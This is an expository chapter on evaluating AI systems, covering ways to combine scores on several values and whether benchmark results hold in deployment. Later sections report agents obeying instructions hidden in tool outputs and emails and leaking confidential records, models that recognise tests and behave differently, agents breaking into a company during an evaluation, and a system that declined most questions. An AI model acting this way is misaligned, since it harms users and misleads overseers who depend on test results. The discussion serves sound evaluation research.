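Kirk and colleagues expect that deliberation may produce different results from asking people individually. Researchers could test this by asking people for their views before and after a discussion, then comparing any changes with those among people who answered twice without one. But a change of mind wouldn't prove that the later view is better informed, since a confident speaker can persuade a group of something false. Members of a group also influence one another, so 24 people in four groups provide less independent evidence than 24 people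 interviewed alone.

Who is in each group also matters. Balloli and colleagues kept patients and clinicians in separate groups, which probably made it easier for patients to criticise their care but meant that the two sides never discussed the forwarding of questions together. In a joint meeting, patients could have asked what a clinic does with a worrying message, and clinicians could have learned why some patients would rather not send one. They might still have disagreed, but it would have been clearer how much of the conflict came from misunderstanding when clinics report patients and how much from different views about privacy.

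## Can results on many values be combined into one verdict?

Suppose patients and clinicians agree on every value the childbirth tool should serve. A clinic choosing between two such tools may still struggle to decide, because one protects privacy better while the other gives more useful answers. If evaluators report only a separate result for each value, the clinic gets a profile. Aggregation is any rule that turns a profile into one score, ranking or verdict. Whoever picks the rule also decides, knowingly or not, how much of one value can make up for a loss of another.

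### Weighted averages

The most common rule is the weighted average. If s_j is a system's score on value j, and w_j is the weight of that value, with all the weights adding up to 1, then:

overall score = Σ_j w_j × s_j

When scores on several values are combined into one, the choice of weights can change which system ranks higher, even if the test results stay the same. Suppose System X scores 90 for helpfulness and 50 for privacy, while System Y scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, X gets 70 and Y gets 67.5. If privacy has weight p and helpfulness has weight 1 − p, X gets 90 − 40p and Y gets 60 + 15p, so Y overtakes X once p exceeds about 0.55.

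In a weighted average, a gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another, at the same rate however low the second score falls. With equal weights, a system that scores 100 for helpfulness and 0 for privacy ranks above one that scores 49 for both. The formula that Sorensen and colleagues describe for people's ratings would penalise the zero more heavily, but someone would have to choose the size of the penalty.

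A value's influence on the combined score can also differ from its stated weight. If every model scores between 94 and 97 for safety and between 40 and 90 for capability, safety can change an equally weighted average by at most 1.5 points and capability by up to 25. Ranking models by this average is therefore roughly the same as ranking them by capability.

Averages also need scores whose differences are meaningful. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a criterion such as interpretability may only rank systems. An evaluator can number the grades "poor", "fair" and "good" from 1 to 3, but this doesn't make the step from poor to fair equal to the step from fair to good.

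### Are values comparable?

These problems would be merely technical if all values were amounts of one thing, such as well-being, but value pluralists deny that they are. Isaiah Berlin argued in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that people's ultimate aims are many and can conflict, and that values can't all be graded on one scale. In his view, people who give up some liberty for equality have still lost liberty, even if they chose well.

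Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They respect some things, love some and merely use others. If a company owes its users privacy out of respect, it misunderstands privacy by offering them faster answers in exchange.

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes this from incomparability, where no comparison is possible. Someone with no common unit for privacy and convenience can still judge that slightly faster answers don't justify publishing everyone's medical records.

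Suppose a clinic thinks neither of two chatbots is better overall, because one protects records better and the other explains things better. The clinic may still think so after a small improvement to the first, such as a slightly clearer font. In that case the two weren't exactly equal, because if they had been, any improvement would have made the first one better. Chang describes such options as "on a par". A weighted average can't represent this, because it gives each chatbot a single score, and one score must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other.

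A defender of averages can reply that the clinic just hasn't decided on the weights. Both views lead to similar practical advice, which is not to base any decision on a half-point lead in an overall score.

### Counting wins

Evaluators can avoid comparing points on different scales by using only the order of the models on each metric. One way to do this is the mean win rate, which HELM uses to combine results across scenarios. For each metric, evaluators calculate the share of the other models that a model beats, then average these shares over the metrics. The mean win rate always gives the same ranking as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method that averages each candidate's ranks.

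Another rule is pairwise majority, which compares two models at a time. Each metric counts as one vote, and the model that does better on more metrics wins.

Gordienko and colleagues tried both rules on HELM's results for MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, which cover 23 language models and 57 subjects. In formal logic, three of the models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Seconds per answer (lower is better) | Bytes per answer (lower is better) |
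|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to one of the others on two of the three metrics, so no ranking agrees with all three results, a problem known as a Condorcet cycle.

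The cycle arises partly because the rule ignores the size of each win. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by 0.08 seconds and about a sixth of a byte, but is right in only 40% of cases, compared with GPT-4's 65%. Hardly anyone who saw these figures would choose GPT-3.5 for formal logic. Evaluators who use only rankings avoid having to compare seconds with correct answers, but discard information that most buyers would want.

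Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every combination of three models and three metrics for which they had data, up to 35,420 per subject, so this doesn't mean that cycles are common. The metrics also concern accuracy and efficiency, not ethical values such as fairness or privacy. Cycles could occur with ethical values too, since the mathematics doesn't depend on what the metrics measure, but these results don't show how often they would.

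Mean win rate never produces a cycle. In the formal logic example, each model wins three of its six comparisons, so all three tie at 50%. But if we add a hypothetical fourth model that comes last on accuracy and length and is faster only than GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 each win six of their nine comparisons (67%), while GPT-4 wins five (56%). Adding this model drops GPT-4 from a tie to third place, even though GPT-4 beats it on two of the three metrics.

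This also happened with real models. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models by average rank on accuracy, time and length. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found that adding one model reversed the order of at least two of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects. A company could therefore improve its model's position by adding a suitable weak model to the leaderboard.

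### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble doesn't come from a poor choice of rule. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings on two or more metrics into one overall ranking of three or more models. It lists five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is a coherent ranking, without cycles.
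- If one model beats another on every metric, it also ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the metrics rank those two, not on any third model.
- No single metric always decides the result regardless of the others.

No rule for combining the results can satisfy all five conditions. Pairwise majority can produce cycles, and adding a third model can change the order of two others under mean win rate. An evaluator could avoid both problems by ranking models on accuracy alone, but then the other values would have no effect on the ranking.

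The theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input. A weighted average uses the scores themselves, so it can satisfy the corresponding conditions, but its users have to assume that points on different tests are comparable.

Gordienko and colleagues instead question the first condition. A voting rule for elections must handle any combination of votes, but benchmark metrics tend to be related in regular ways. For example, large models are often more accurate and slower. If some combinations of rankings never occur, a rule that would fail on them may still work in practice.

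### When majority rankings work

The best-known condition under which pairwise majority works is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if evaluators can arrange the models along a line so that, on each metric, one model is best and the others get steadily worse with distance from it in either direction. The line might run from small models to large ones, with the fastest model at the small end and the most accurate near the large end.

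With three models, this means the one in the middle is not the worst on any metric. In the formal logic example, none of the models can go in the middle, because GPT-4 is the slowest, Qwen1.5 gives the longest answers and GPT-3.5 is the least accurate. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority gives a coherent ranking whenever the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd.

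Gordienko and colleagues compare two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 on the subject of human aging. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 was never worst, so it can go in the middle. It also beat each of the others on two of the three metrics. A coherent majority ranking is therefore possible even when each metric has a different winner.

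They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them, or 41%. With exactly three metrics, the results for individual subjects depended heavily on which metrics they used:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Coherent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 82.39% | 99.94% |
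| One accuracy metric, two efficiency metrics | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The highest figures are the least useful because the accuracy metrics differ only in details, such as how much extra text they allow around the right answer, and so rank the models almost identically. Two of them will usually outvote one efficiency metric, and the resulting ranking is coherent because it is close to a ranking by accuracy. Someone could make a particular value dominate the ranking in the same way, by adding several near-copies of its metric.

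Majority rankings were also less often coherent when more models were compared. With three metrics, they were coherent in 98% of cases for three models but only 80% for nine. Another collection, OpenML, compares seven conventional machine-learning methods on accuracy and two kinds of computing time. Single-peakedness held in none of its 80 datasets, but pairwise majority still gave a coherent ranking in 40 of them. This is possible because single-peakedness is sufficient for a coherent ranking but not necessary.

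When there is no coherent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one. If there isn't one, evaluators can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, 21 of the other 40 datasets had a single winner, and 18 more had a group smaller than the full set of models. Evaluators then have to narrow the group by asking what matters most in the application, which raises the question of weights again.

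### Diversity against stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat the tasks in a benchmark as voters. They examine diversity, the degree to which the tasks rank the models differently, and sensitivity, the degree to which irrelevant changes affect the overall ranking. They studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The page for the accompanying software, *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), gives two examples of irrelevant changes: adding weak models and altering a metric in ways that shouldn't matter.

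Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to trivial changes. Part of the reason is that when tasks rank the models differently, the overall ranking depends on the details of the rule used to combine them. If every task ranks the models in the same order, any sensible rule will reproduce that order.

A weighted average can have this problem too. Evaluators often rescale test scores so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100. For example, an evaluator using equal weights might compare Systems X and Y from above, then add a third system that is worse than both for helpfulness and privacy.

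| Third system's scores for helpfulness and privacy | X after rescaling | Y after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 55 and 10 | 80.8 | 57.1 |
| 10 and 45 | 58.3 | 81.3 |

X wins clearly in one case and Y in the other, although nobody would choose the third system in either. The rescaling was meant to make the two tests comparable, but it made their relative weight depend on the third system's scores.

This is a problem for a single ranking based on a holistic evaluation, because such an evaluation deliberately includes values on which systems differ. An evaluator could make the ranking stable by repeating one test ten times, but the ranking would then contain no more information than that test.

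### Pareto dominance

Pareto dominance compares systems without weights or a common scale. One system Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a buyer who cares only about the measured values has no reason to choose a system outside it.

Dominance rarely decides between two systems when there are many values. Suppose two systems are equally likely to be ahead on any value, independently of the others. With k values, the chance that one system dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 50% for two values but less than 1% for eight. Real values are often correlated, so dominance is more common than this, but it still fails to decide between systems in ordinary cases. None of the six TrustGen models in the earlier table dominates another on the four values shown.

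Being on the frontier is also a weak recommendation. A chatbot that gives patients' records to anyone who asks will be on the frontier if it is slightly faster than all its rivals. To exclude that chatbot, an evaluator has to decide that some results are unacceptable whatever else a system does well.

### Minimum levels

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, propose minimum levels of this kind for AI systems that professionals rely on. They want to know when a user has good enough grounds to rely on an answer, and they set three conditions:

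- The system makes the limits of its competence clear (epistemic humility).
- Users can inspect, question and contest its answers (epistemic access).
- The system treats users and affected communities as people whose knowledge counts (resistance to epistemic injustice).

Each condition has its own threshold, which depends on the context. A system must meet all three, so a very good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. Karnatak and colleagues take this structure from accounts like Anderson's, on which different values don't reduce to one score.

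One of their cases makes the idea plausible. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models that match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the comparisons by race. A better explanation of the ranking might help a recruiter notice the bias, but it wouldn't correct the ranking or remove the applicants' disadvantage. It would therefore be odd to let a high score for explanations cancel out a low one for fairness.

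Minimum thresholds also have drawbacks. If several systems pass, the thresholds don't help a buyer choose between them, and if none pass, the buyer may have to keep a worse arrangement that nobody has tested. A system just below one threshold fails even if it is excellent in every other respect. Karnatak and colleagues don't say where the thresholds should be, and they describe their account as normative rather than a ready-made scoring method.

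### Profiles with vetoes

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) present a numerical framework from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. They start from the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness and report a profile with eight parts: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. They convert each test result into one of five bands, from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"), and estimate its uncertainty. If no suitable test of a part exists for a system, they mark that part as not applicable instead of giving it a zero.

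Raza and colleagues don't average the eight parts by default, because capability tests could dominate the average and hide poor safety. They accept that a particular decision, such as whether to deploy a system, may need a weighted summary, but they set no default weights. Evaluators must declare the weights before scoring, record them and justify them for the intended use. This prevents a company from trying different weights until its product ranks first.

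Three vetoes override the ordinary bands:

- If at least 40% of a benchmark's items may have been in the model's training data, its result doesn't count.
- If at least 20% of an agent's actions break a safety rule, its safety band is 0 and evaluators flag it as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions.
- If an agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact or irreversible actions, its oversight band can't be higher than 1 ("below expectations").

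A profile with vetoes keeps more information than a single score, and speed can't make up for dangerous behaviour. But the profile still combines some results. The safety part, for instance, covers toxic text, resistance to jailbreaks and leaks of private data, so a reader who cares mainly about privacy still has to look at the separate tests.

### Who justifies the cut-offs?

The veto on unsafe actions is less strict than it looks, because the framework classes a violation rate between 10% and 20% as "adequate". Suppose 15% of an agent's actions break a safety rule and a typical task takes 20 actions. The agent then breaks three rules per task on average and, if violations are independent, completes only 0.85^20, or about 4%, of tasks without one. Even at a violation rate of 4%, which the framework classes as "excellent", more than half of the tasks would include a violation. Some violations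 may be trivial, but the rate doesn't distinguish them from serious ones.

The same bands apply to different kinds of failure. A speech-recognition system that gets 15% of words wrong and an agent that breaks safety rules in 15% of its actions both count as "adequate". The vetoes also create sharp jumps. In a test with 1,000 actions, an agent with 199 violations is "adequate" and one with 200 is "unacceptable". An agent that asks for confirmation before exactly 80% of its irreversible actions is rated "excellent" on asking for confirmation, although it carries out the other 20% without asking.

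Raza and colleagues call the cut-offs defaults that can be revised. They leave it to future work to adjust them to particular uses and to check whether the profiles predict what happens after deployment. Until then, the cut-offs are better read as placeholders than as findings about acceptable risk.

A cut-off needs a reason that people can examine, such as a comparison of benefits and harms. If each action by an agent saves $1 of staff time and the average violation costs $50, the agent does more harm than good once its violation rate exceeds 1/50, or 2%. The break-even rate would be 20% only if the average violation cost $5. This calculation puts staff time and harm on one scale, so a threshold that seems to avoid trade-offs may depend on a trade-off that somebody made earlier.

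The company may also get the savings while its customers suffer the harm, in which case the break-even rate doesn't settle how much risk the customers should have to accept. Evaluators could instead use a legal limit, a professional standard, or the error rate of people who do the same work now. Each has some authority that a round number lacks. The people at risk should have a say in the choice, since it partly concerns what they can legitimately expect.

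### When improving one property harms another

Values can conflict when a system is being built as well as when a finished one is scored, because improving one property can make another worse. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) reviews such conflicts among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to express uncertainty, and finds examples for all ten pairs.

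Privacy can reduce fairness, for instance. During training, each example changes the model a little, and examples that the model gets badly wrong normally change it more. The standard way to train with differential privacy limits the size of each change and then adds noise. If g is the size of the change and C is the limit, the example's influence becomes:

g × min(1, C/g)

With C = 1, a typical example with g = 0.8 keeps all its influence, while one from a small or difficult group with g = 4 is cut to 1 and loses three-quarters of its influence. So the model learns less from the people it already serves worst, which can widen the accuracy gap between groups.

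Making a model more robust can reduce privacy. Developers often train models on inputs that an attacker has altered, so that the models learn to resist such attacks. Cresswell reports a study of six of these defences, all of which made it easier for an outsider to work out whether a particular person's data had been used in training.

Testing for fairness can also reduce privacy. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups equally, a company usually has to collect data on ethnicity, which it could then leak. Explanations create a similar risk because they show attackers, as well as users, more about how a model works.

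Cresswell chose examples of harm and left out cases where two properties improve together, so the review can't show how often conflicts occur or how large they are. Cresswell focuses on classification models but also mentions similar problems in language models. Finding one bad interaction for each pair of properties is good evidence that developers should check for conflicts, but weaker evidence that the conflicts are unavoidable.

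Some conflicts between values, such as the one between caution and usefulness, shrink when developers have better resources. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system Karnatak also worked on, which answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports. It declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time when it had about 50 reports, and users took this as a sign that it wasn't much good. Once the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could see a refusal as a judgement about the evidence.

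A scoring rule can influence how developers respond to an engineering conflict, even though it can't resolve the conflict. If an overall score gives accuracy most of the weight, developers will tend to accept a loss of privacy for a small gain in accuracy. Cresswell advises developers to work with users and the people affected to rank the properties by importance before they start, and to measure how every change to one property affects all the others.

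A model can score high on one value and low on another even if improving the first did not worsen the second. In TrustGen, for example, o1-mini scored high on safety and low on ethics, but OpenAI may have worked harder on safety than on ethics. To find out whether making the model safer made it less ethical, developers would have to change one property of the same model and measure the effect on the others.

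### The case for a single score

A hospital must still buy one triage system or none, and a regulator must allow a product or forbid it. If an evaluator reports eight separate results, the buyer has to weigh them, perhaps quickly and without telling anyone how. A published formula for combining the results at least lets other people see the weights and object to them. It also makes it harder to treat two similar products differently because one was sold more persuasively.

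This is a good argument for stating weights openly, but a weaker one for ranking every system on a single scale. A buyer needs a winner or a short list to examine further, which is easier to defend than a complete ranking. Gordienko and colleagues checked how varying each model's running time by up to 10% would affect the MMLU results where pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking. The winner was certain to stay the same in 86% of cases, but the whole ranking in only 67%.

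Regulators often decide whether a product is good enough, so minimum levels suit them better than averages. A hospital can also use minimum levels to reject unacceptable systems, then drop any that another one dominates. If two or more are left, it has to weight the values, but it can check how much its choice depends on the weights. Between Systems X and Y, for example, X is better if privacy gets less than about 55% of the weight, and Y is better if it gets more.

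## Do test results hold once a system is in use?

A hospital that has settled its weights and chosen a system is still relying on test scores, but its patients are affected by how the system behaves on the wards. That behavior can differ from the test results even if every score is accurate, because staff will use the system in situations that the test didn't include.

### Trustworthiness as an average over real situations

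Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, state this problem formally for agents, in what they call the Holographic Agent Assessment Framework (HAAF). They define an agent's trustworthiness as its average result over all the situations it meets in use. Common situations count for more than rare ones, and each property gets its own average. In symbols:

T(a) = E[m(a, s)], with s drawn from P_deploy

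Here m(a, s) is the list of agent a's results in situation s, one per property, and E is the average. P_deploy describes how often each situation occurs in real use. A benchmark samples from a different distribution, P_bench, so its average can be a poor estimate of T(a).

Suppose a clinic's agent handles 100,000 emails a month. One email in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction from an attacker, and the agent obeys half of these instructions by sending a patient's record to a stranger. It makes no other mistakes. The agent then leaks 50 records a month, but it would get a perfect score on a benchmark of 500 ordinary emails. Even a test on 500 emails drawn at random from the clinic's own inbox would probably show no leaks, since the chance of that is 0.9995^500, or about 78%.

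Even when evaluators know the average exactly, it is a poor guide to rare, grave failures. In this example it is 99.95%, which sounds excellent. Qi and colleagues therefore let evaluators give extra weight to situations where failure would do great damage. The result then measures risk instead of estimating average behaviour.

Evaluators can also test rare situations on purpose. With 100 emails that contain hidden instructions, they would see about 50 leaks. If one email in 1,000 contains such instructions once the system is in use, the overall leak rate is about 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.05%. But evaluators can calculate this only if they know how common these emails are, and they have to get that figure from real use.

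### HAAF's experiments

Qi and colleagues measure five properties:

- reliability: the agent completes legitimate tasks correctly and doesn't refuse them
- robustness: it keeps to its task despite hidden instructions or faulty data
- safety: it stays within its permissions and gets confirmation before risky actions
- social-ethical alignment: it treats people fairly, resists manipulation and protects information about others
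- operational integrity: it copes with broken tools and tight budgets, and leaves a record that people can check

These are properties of the whole system in use, including its instructions, tools and safeguards, and not of the model alone.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model, worked with simulated office tools, such as a file store and a messaging service. It broke the rules in four of 24 scenarios (16.7%). In two, it followed instructions hidden in a tool's output. In the third, it sent confidential data outside the organisation, and in the fourth, it forwarded staff records under emotional pressure.

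Qi and colleagues then added two defences. One marks everything a tool returns as untrusted, and the other blocks high-risk actions, to imitate a person who has to approve them. With these defences, the model broke the rules in one scenario (4.2%), where the user had directly asked it to send confidential data, and it didn't start refusing legitimate requests. That is three fewer scenarios than before, and they had designed the defences after seeing the model fail in those same scenarios.

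The second experiment is stronger evidence because it tested the same defences on 13 other systems in 100 scenarios, 76 of them new. Without the defences, most systems scored close to 1 for reliability but far lower for safety. The paper's text gives a median safety score of 0.18, but the figures in its table give 0.23. GLM-5 did better than Llama-3.1-8B on safety but worse on robustness, so neither was better on every measure.

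All 13 systems improved with the defences, and two no longer failed at all. But Qwen3-32B improved very little. Most of its failures came from harmful requests by the user, and marking a tool's output as untrusted doesn't help against those.

Qi and colleagues wrote the scenarios rather than taking them from real use, filled them with synthetic data, and deliberately made the attacks in the larger set hard to spot. In terms of their formula, they sampled from P_bench, so a safety score of 0.23 doesn't mean that an agent breaks the rules in 77% of its daily work. They say the natural next step is to use records of actual deployments.

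### From capability to wider effects

Even a representative sample of requests would not show what people do with the answers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes evaluation at three levels: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The idea comes from safety engineering, where testing components separately proved inadequate for systems in which people and software interact freely.

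They use misinformation as an example, and each level needs a different kind of study:

| Level | What evaluators want to know | Study needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often the system makes false statements | Fixed tests and attempts to provoke errors |
| Human interaction | Whether users believe them | Observation of people using the system in a particular setting |
| Systemic impact | Whether public knowledge or trust in the media suffers | Data on populations and institutions over a long period |

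Suppose two news apps use the same model, which gives a false answer in 4% of cases. One app links to its sources, and half of the readers who get a false answer notice. In the other app, only one in ten notices. A capability test gives both apps the same result, but the first misleads its readers in 2% of cases and the second in 3.6%. Simulated users like those in ImpactBench can't supply such figures, because they depend on what real readers notice.

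The third level covers effects that appear only at scale. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives political polarisation as an example. These effects are the hardest to study. If trust in the media falls after millions of people start using chatbots, something else may have caused the fall, and researchers may no longer find a similar group of people who don't use chatbots. Introducing a system later in some regions than in others would make a comparison possible.

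Weidinger and colleagues don't require evaluators to work through the levels in order. A finding at one level can suggest what to look for at another. For instance, if a chatbot serves some users worse than others in a study of human interaction, researchers have reason to check for unequal effects across society.

### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST has tried to combine tests of a model with tests that involve people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application carried out one or more of three tasks: discussing a TV series without giving away the plot, planning a meal, or planning a trip.

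The tasks stand in for more serious risks. Plot spoilers represent private or dangerous information, meals the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and invented travel advice confident false statements in general. This makes testing safe and cheap, but it raises a question of construct validity, because an application that doesn't reveal the end of a series may still reveal a medical record.

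NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, every application with the same task received the same prepared prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make each application break its rules. In field testing, people used each application for its task and then answered a questionnaire. Annotators also assessed the 508 conversations. They counted both releasing forbidden content and withholding permitted content as violations, so an application couldn't do well by refusing everything.

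The example scores from NIST (2025) run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. Each row has a different application and task, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A and B scored as less risky with the prepared prompts than in field testing, while C scored as much more risky. The field scores include the testers' own opinions, which could explain part of the gap, but the annotators' scores alone show the same pattern. For C, the most likely reason is the prompts. There were only eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs, and in one the user wanted the food as raw as possible. In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of its three scores, so C's overall score of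 6.30 depends entirely on those eight prompts.

The annotators' judgements were also unstable. At first they recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, and could not decide on another 111. After calibration, NIST reported 49 violations and 218 cases without one. The share of violations among decided cases fell from 29% to 18%, though the second set is much smaller and may contain a different mix of conversations.

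According to NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, the programme measures whether a system keeps working as users expect in various real contexts, and reports a tree of scores instead of one number. However, the *ARIA Design Document* describes an environment that "simulates deployment contexts". Field testers were told to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip. They said how likely they were to cook the meal, but the questionnaire couldn't establish whether anyone cooked it or became ill.

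Human testers can still find things that a fixed list of prompts would miss. NIST's Mark Przybocki says in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that they can reveal previously unknown effects. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run such evaluations.

### Evaluation in the wild

*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a University of Michigan white paper, recommends studying a system in the work it is meant for and choosing metrics to suit that work. For a system that helps with diagnosis, these could include hospital readmissions as well as diagnostic accuracy. The paper also recommends using data like those the system will encounter in use and checking how results vary between groups of people.

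Their other main recommendation is that evaluators compare the decisions people make with the system and without it, because the effect of an error depends on the workflow. A doctor may treat the system's output as one piece of evidence among many, or as a draft decision to confirm or change. An error matters more in the second case, because a busy doctor may simply approve it.

One method is a shadowing study, in which the system runs on real cases and evaluators see its output, but nobody acts on it. A hospital could run a triage system this way for a month and compare its ratings with what happened to the patients. The hospital would learn how accurate the system is on its own patients without putting them at risk. But to learn whether nurses would follow a bad rating or ignore a good one, it would need a trial in which some staff use the system, like the one with Copenhagen's dispatchers.

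These studies have a narrower scope than benchmarks. A result from one hospital may not apply to another, and hospitals that choose different metrics can't easily compare their systems. Jabbour and colleagues accept that laboratory tests remain valuable because other researchers can repeat them. Their paper is a proposal with two illustrative cases, on summarising clinical notes and moderating online content, so it doesn't establish how much better these studies predict harm than laboratory tests do.

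### Do chatbots repeat their answers?

Most benchmarks produce results for a particular day, but people use chatbots every day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is testing whether chatbots' answers stay the same over time. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks of testing, when the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. They assessed the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. A chatbot is consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when people word the question differently.

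The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the most sensitive political topics. But some presented old figures as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the five chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy, and several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days but answered 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini once calculated how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026 by subtracting July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August, but did not subtract the arrivals on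 1 August.

A change of answer isn't always a fault. A chatbot that named Starmer in June and Burnham in August was right both times, so evaluators have to judge consistency and timeliness together. The football answers are different because the correct answer didn't change. These examples show that a test run on a single day can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens.

In a separate study, reported in HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of more than 700 claims was true. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

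Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of days, with each day independent. Two evaluators who test it on different days will get opposite results 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Repeating each question and publishing the spread of answers would solve this part of the problem with fairly little effort.

### Models that recognise a test

A harder problem arises if a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. In NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators say they worry that models are becoming more aware of tests and changing their behaviour to pass them. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are now so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. This is testimony from people who work with the models,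 and it doesn't include a measure of how often a model recognises a test.

Recognising tests could have a large effect on a model's results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 2% of all tests (0.2 × 10%). If the next version recognises 95%, they will see it in 0.5%. The new version will look four times safer, but it will still misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

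Test results could also look worse than they should if a model recognizes the test and does something reckless because it believes nothing in it is real. That belief can be dangerous if it is false. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an August report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by using real past requests, or real tools with the dangerous functions removed. This may help for a while, but a passing result will still be ambiguous, since the model may behave well in general or may have detected a sign of the test that the evaluators overlooked.

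### What evaluators say their tests can't show

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. Tests with real users and tools are closer to actual use, but their results vary more, so evaluators need more results to reach a firm conclusion.

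Evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had an agreement for five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. A week is enough to run a prepared set of questions, but far too short to find out how a model affects a hospital's decisions.

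The results are still useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, considers them among the best evidence there is on the safety of companies' systems. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a goal beyond the task itself. That finding is important, but models' ability to recognize tests could affect it too, since a model with such a goal would have a reason to hide it.

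### Can monitoring correct a test?

One reply is that a test doesn't have to predict everything, because people can monitor the system after release and correct the assessment. Jabbour and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and regular re-evaluation on new benchmarks. Monitoring can also improve the tests. Qi and colleagues suggest using deployment logs and incident reports to decide which scenarios to include. In the email example, the clinic's logs could supply the missing figure, that one email in 1,000 contains an attack.

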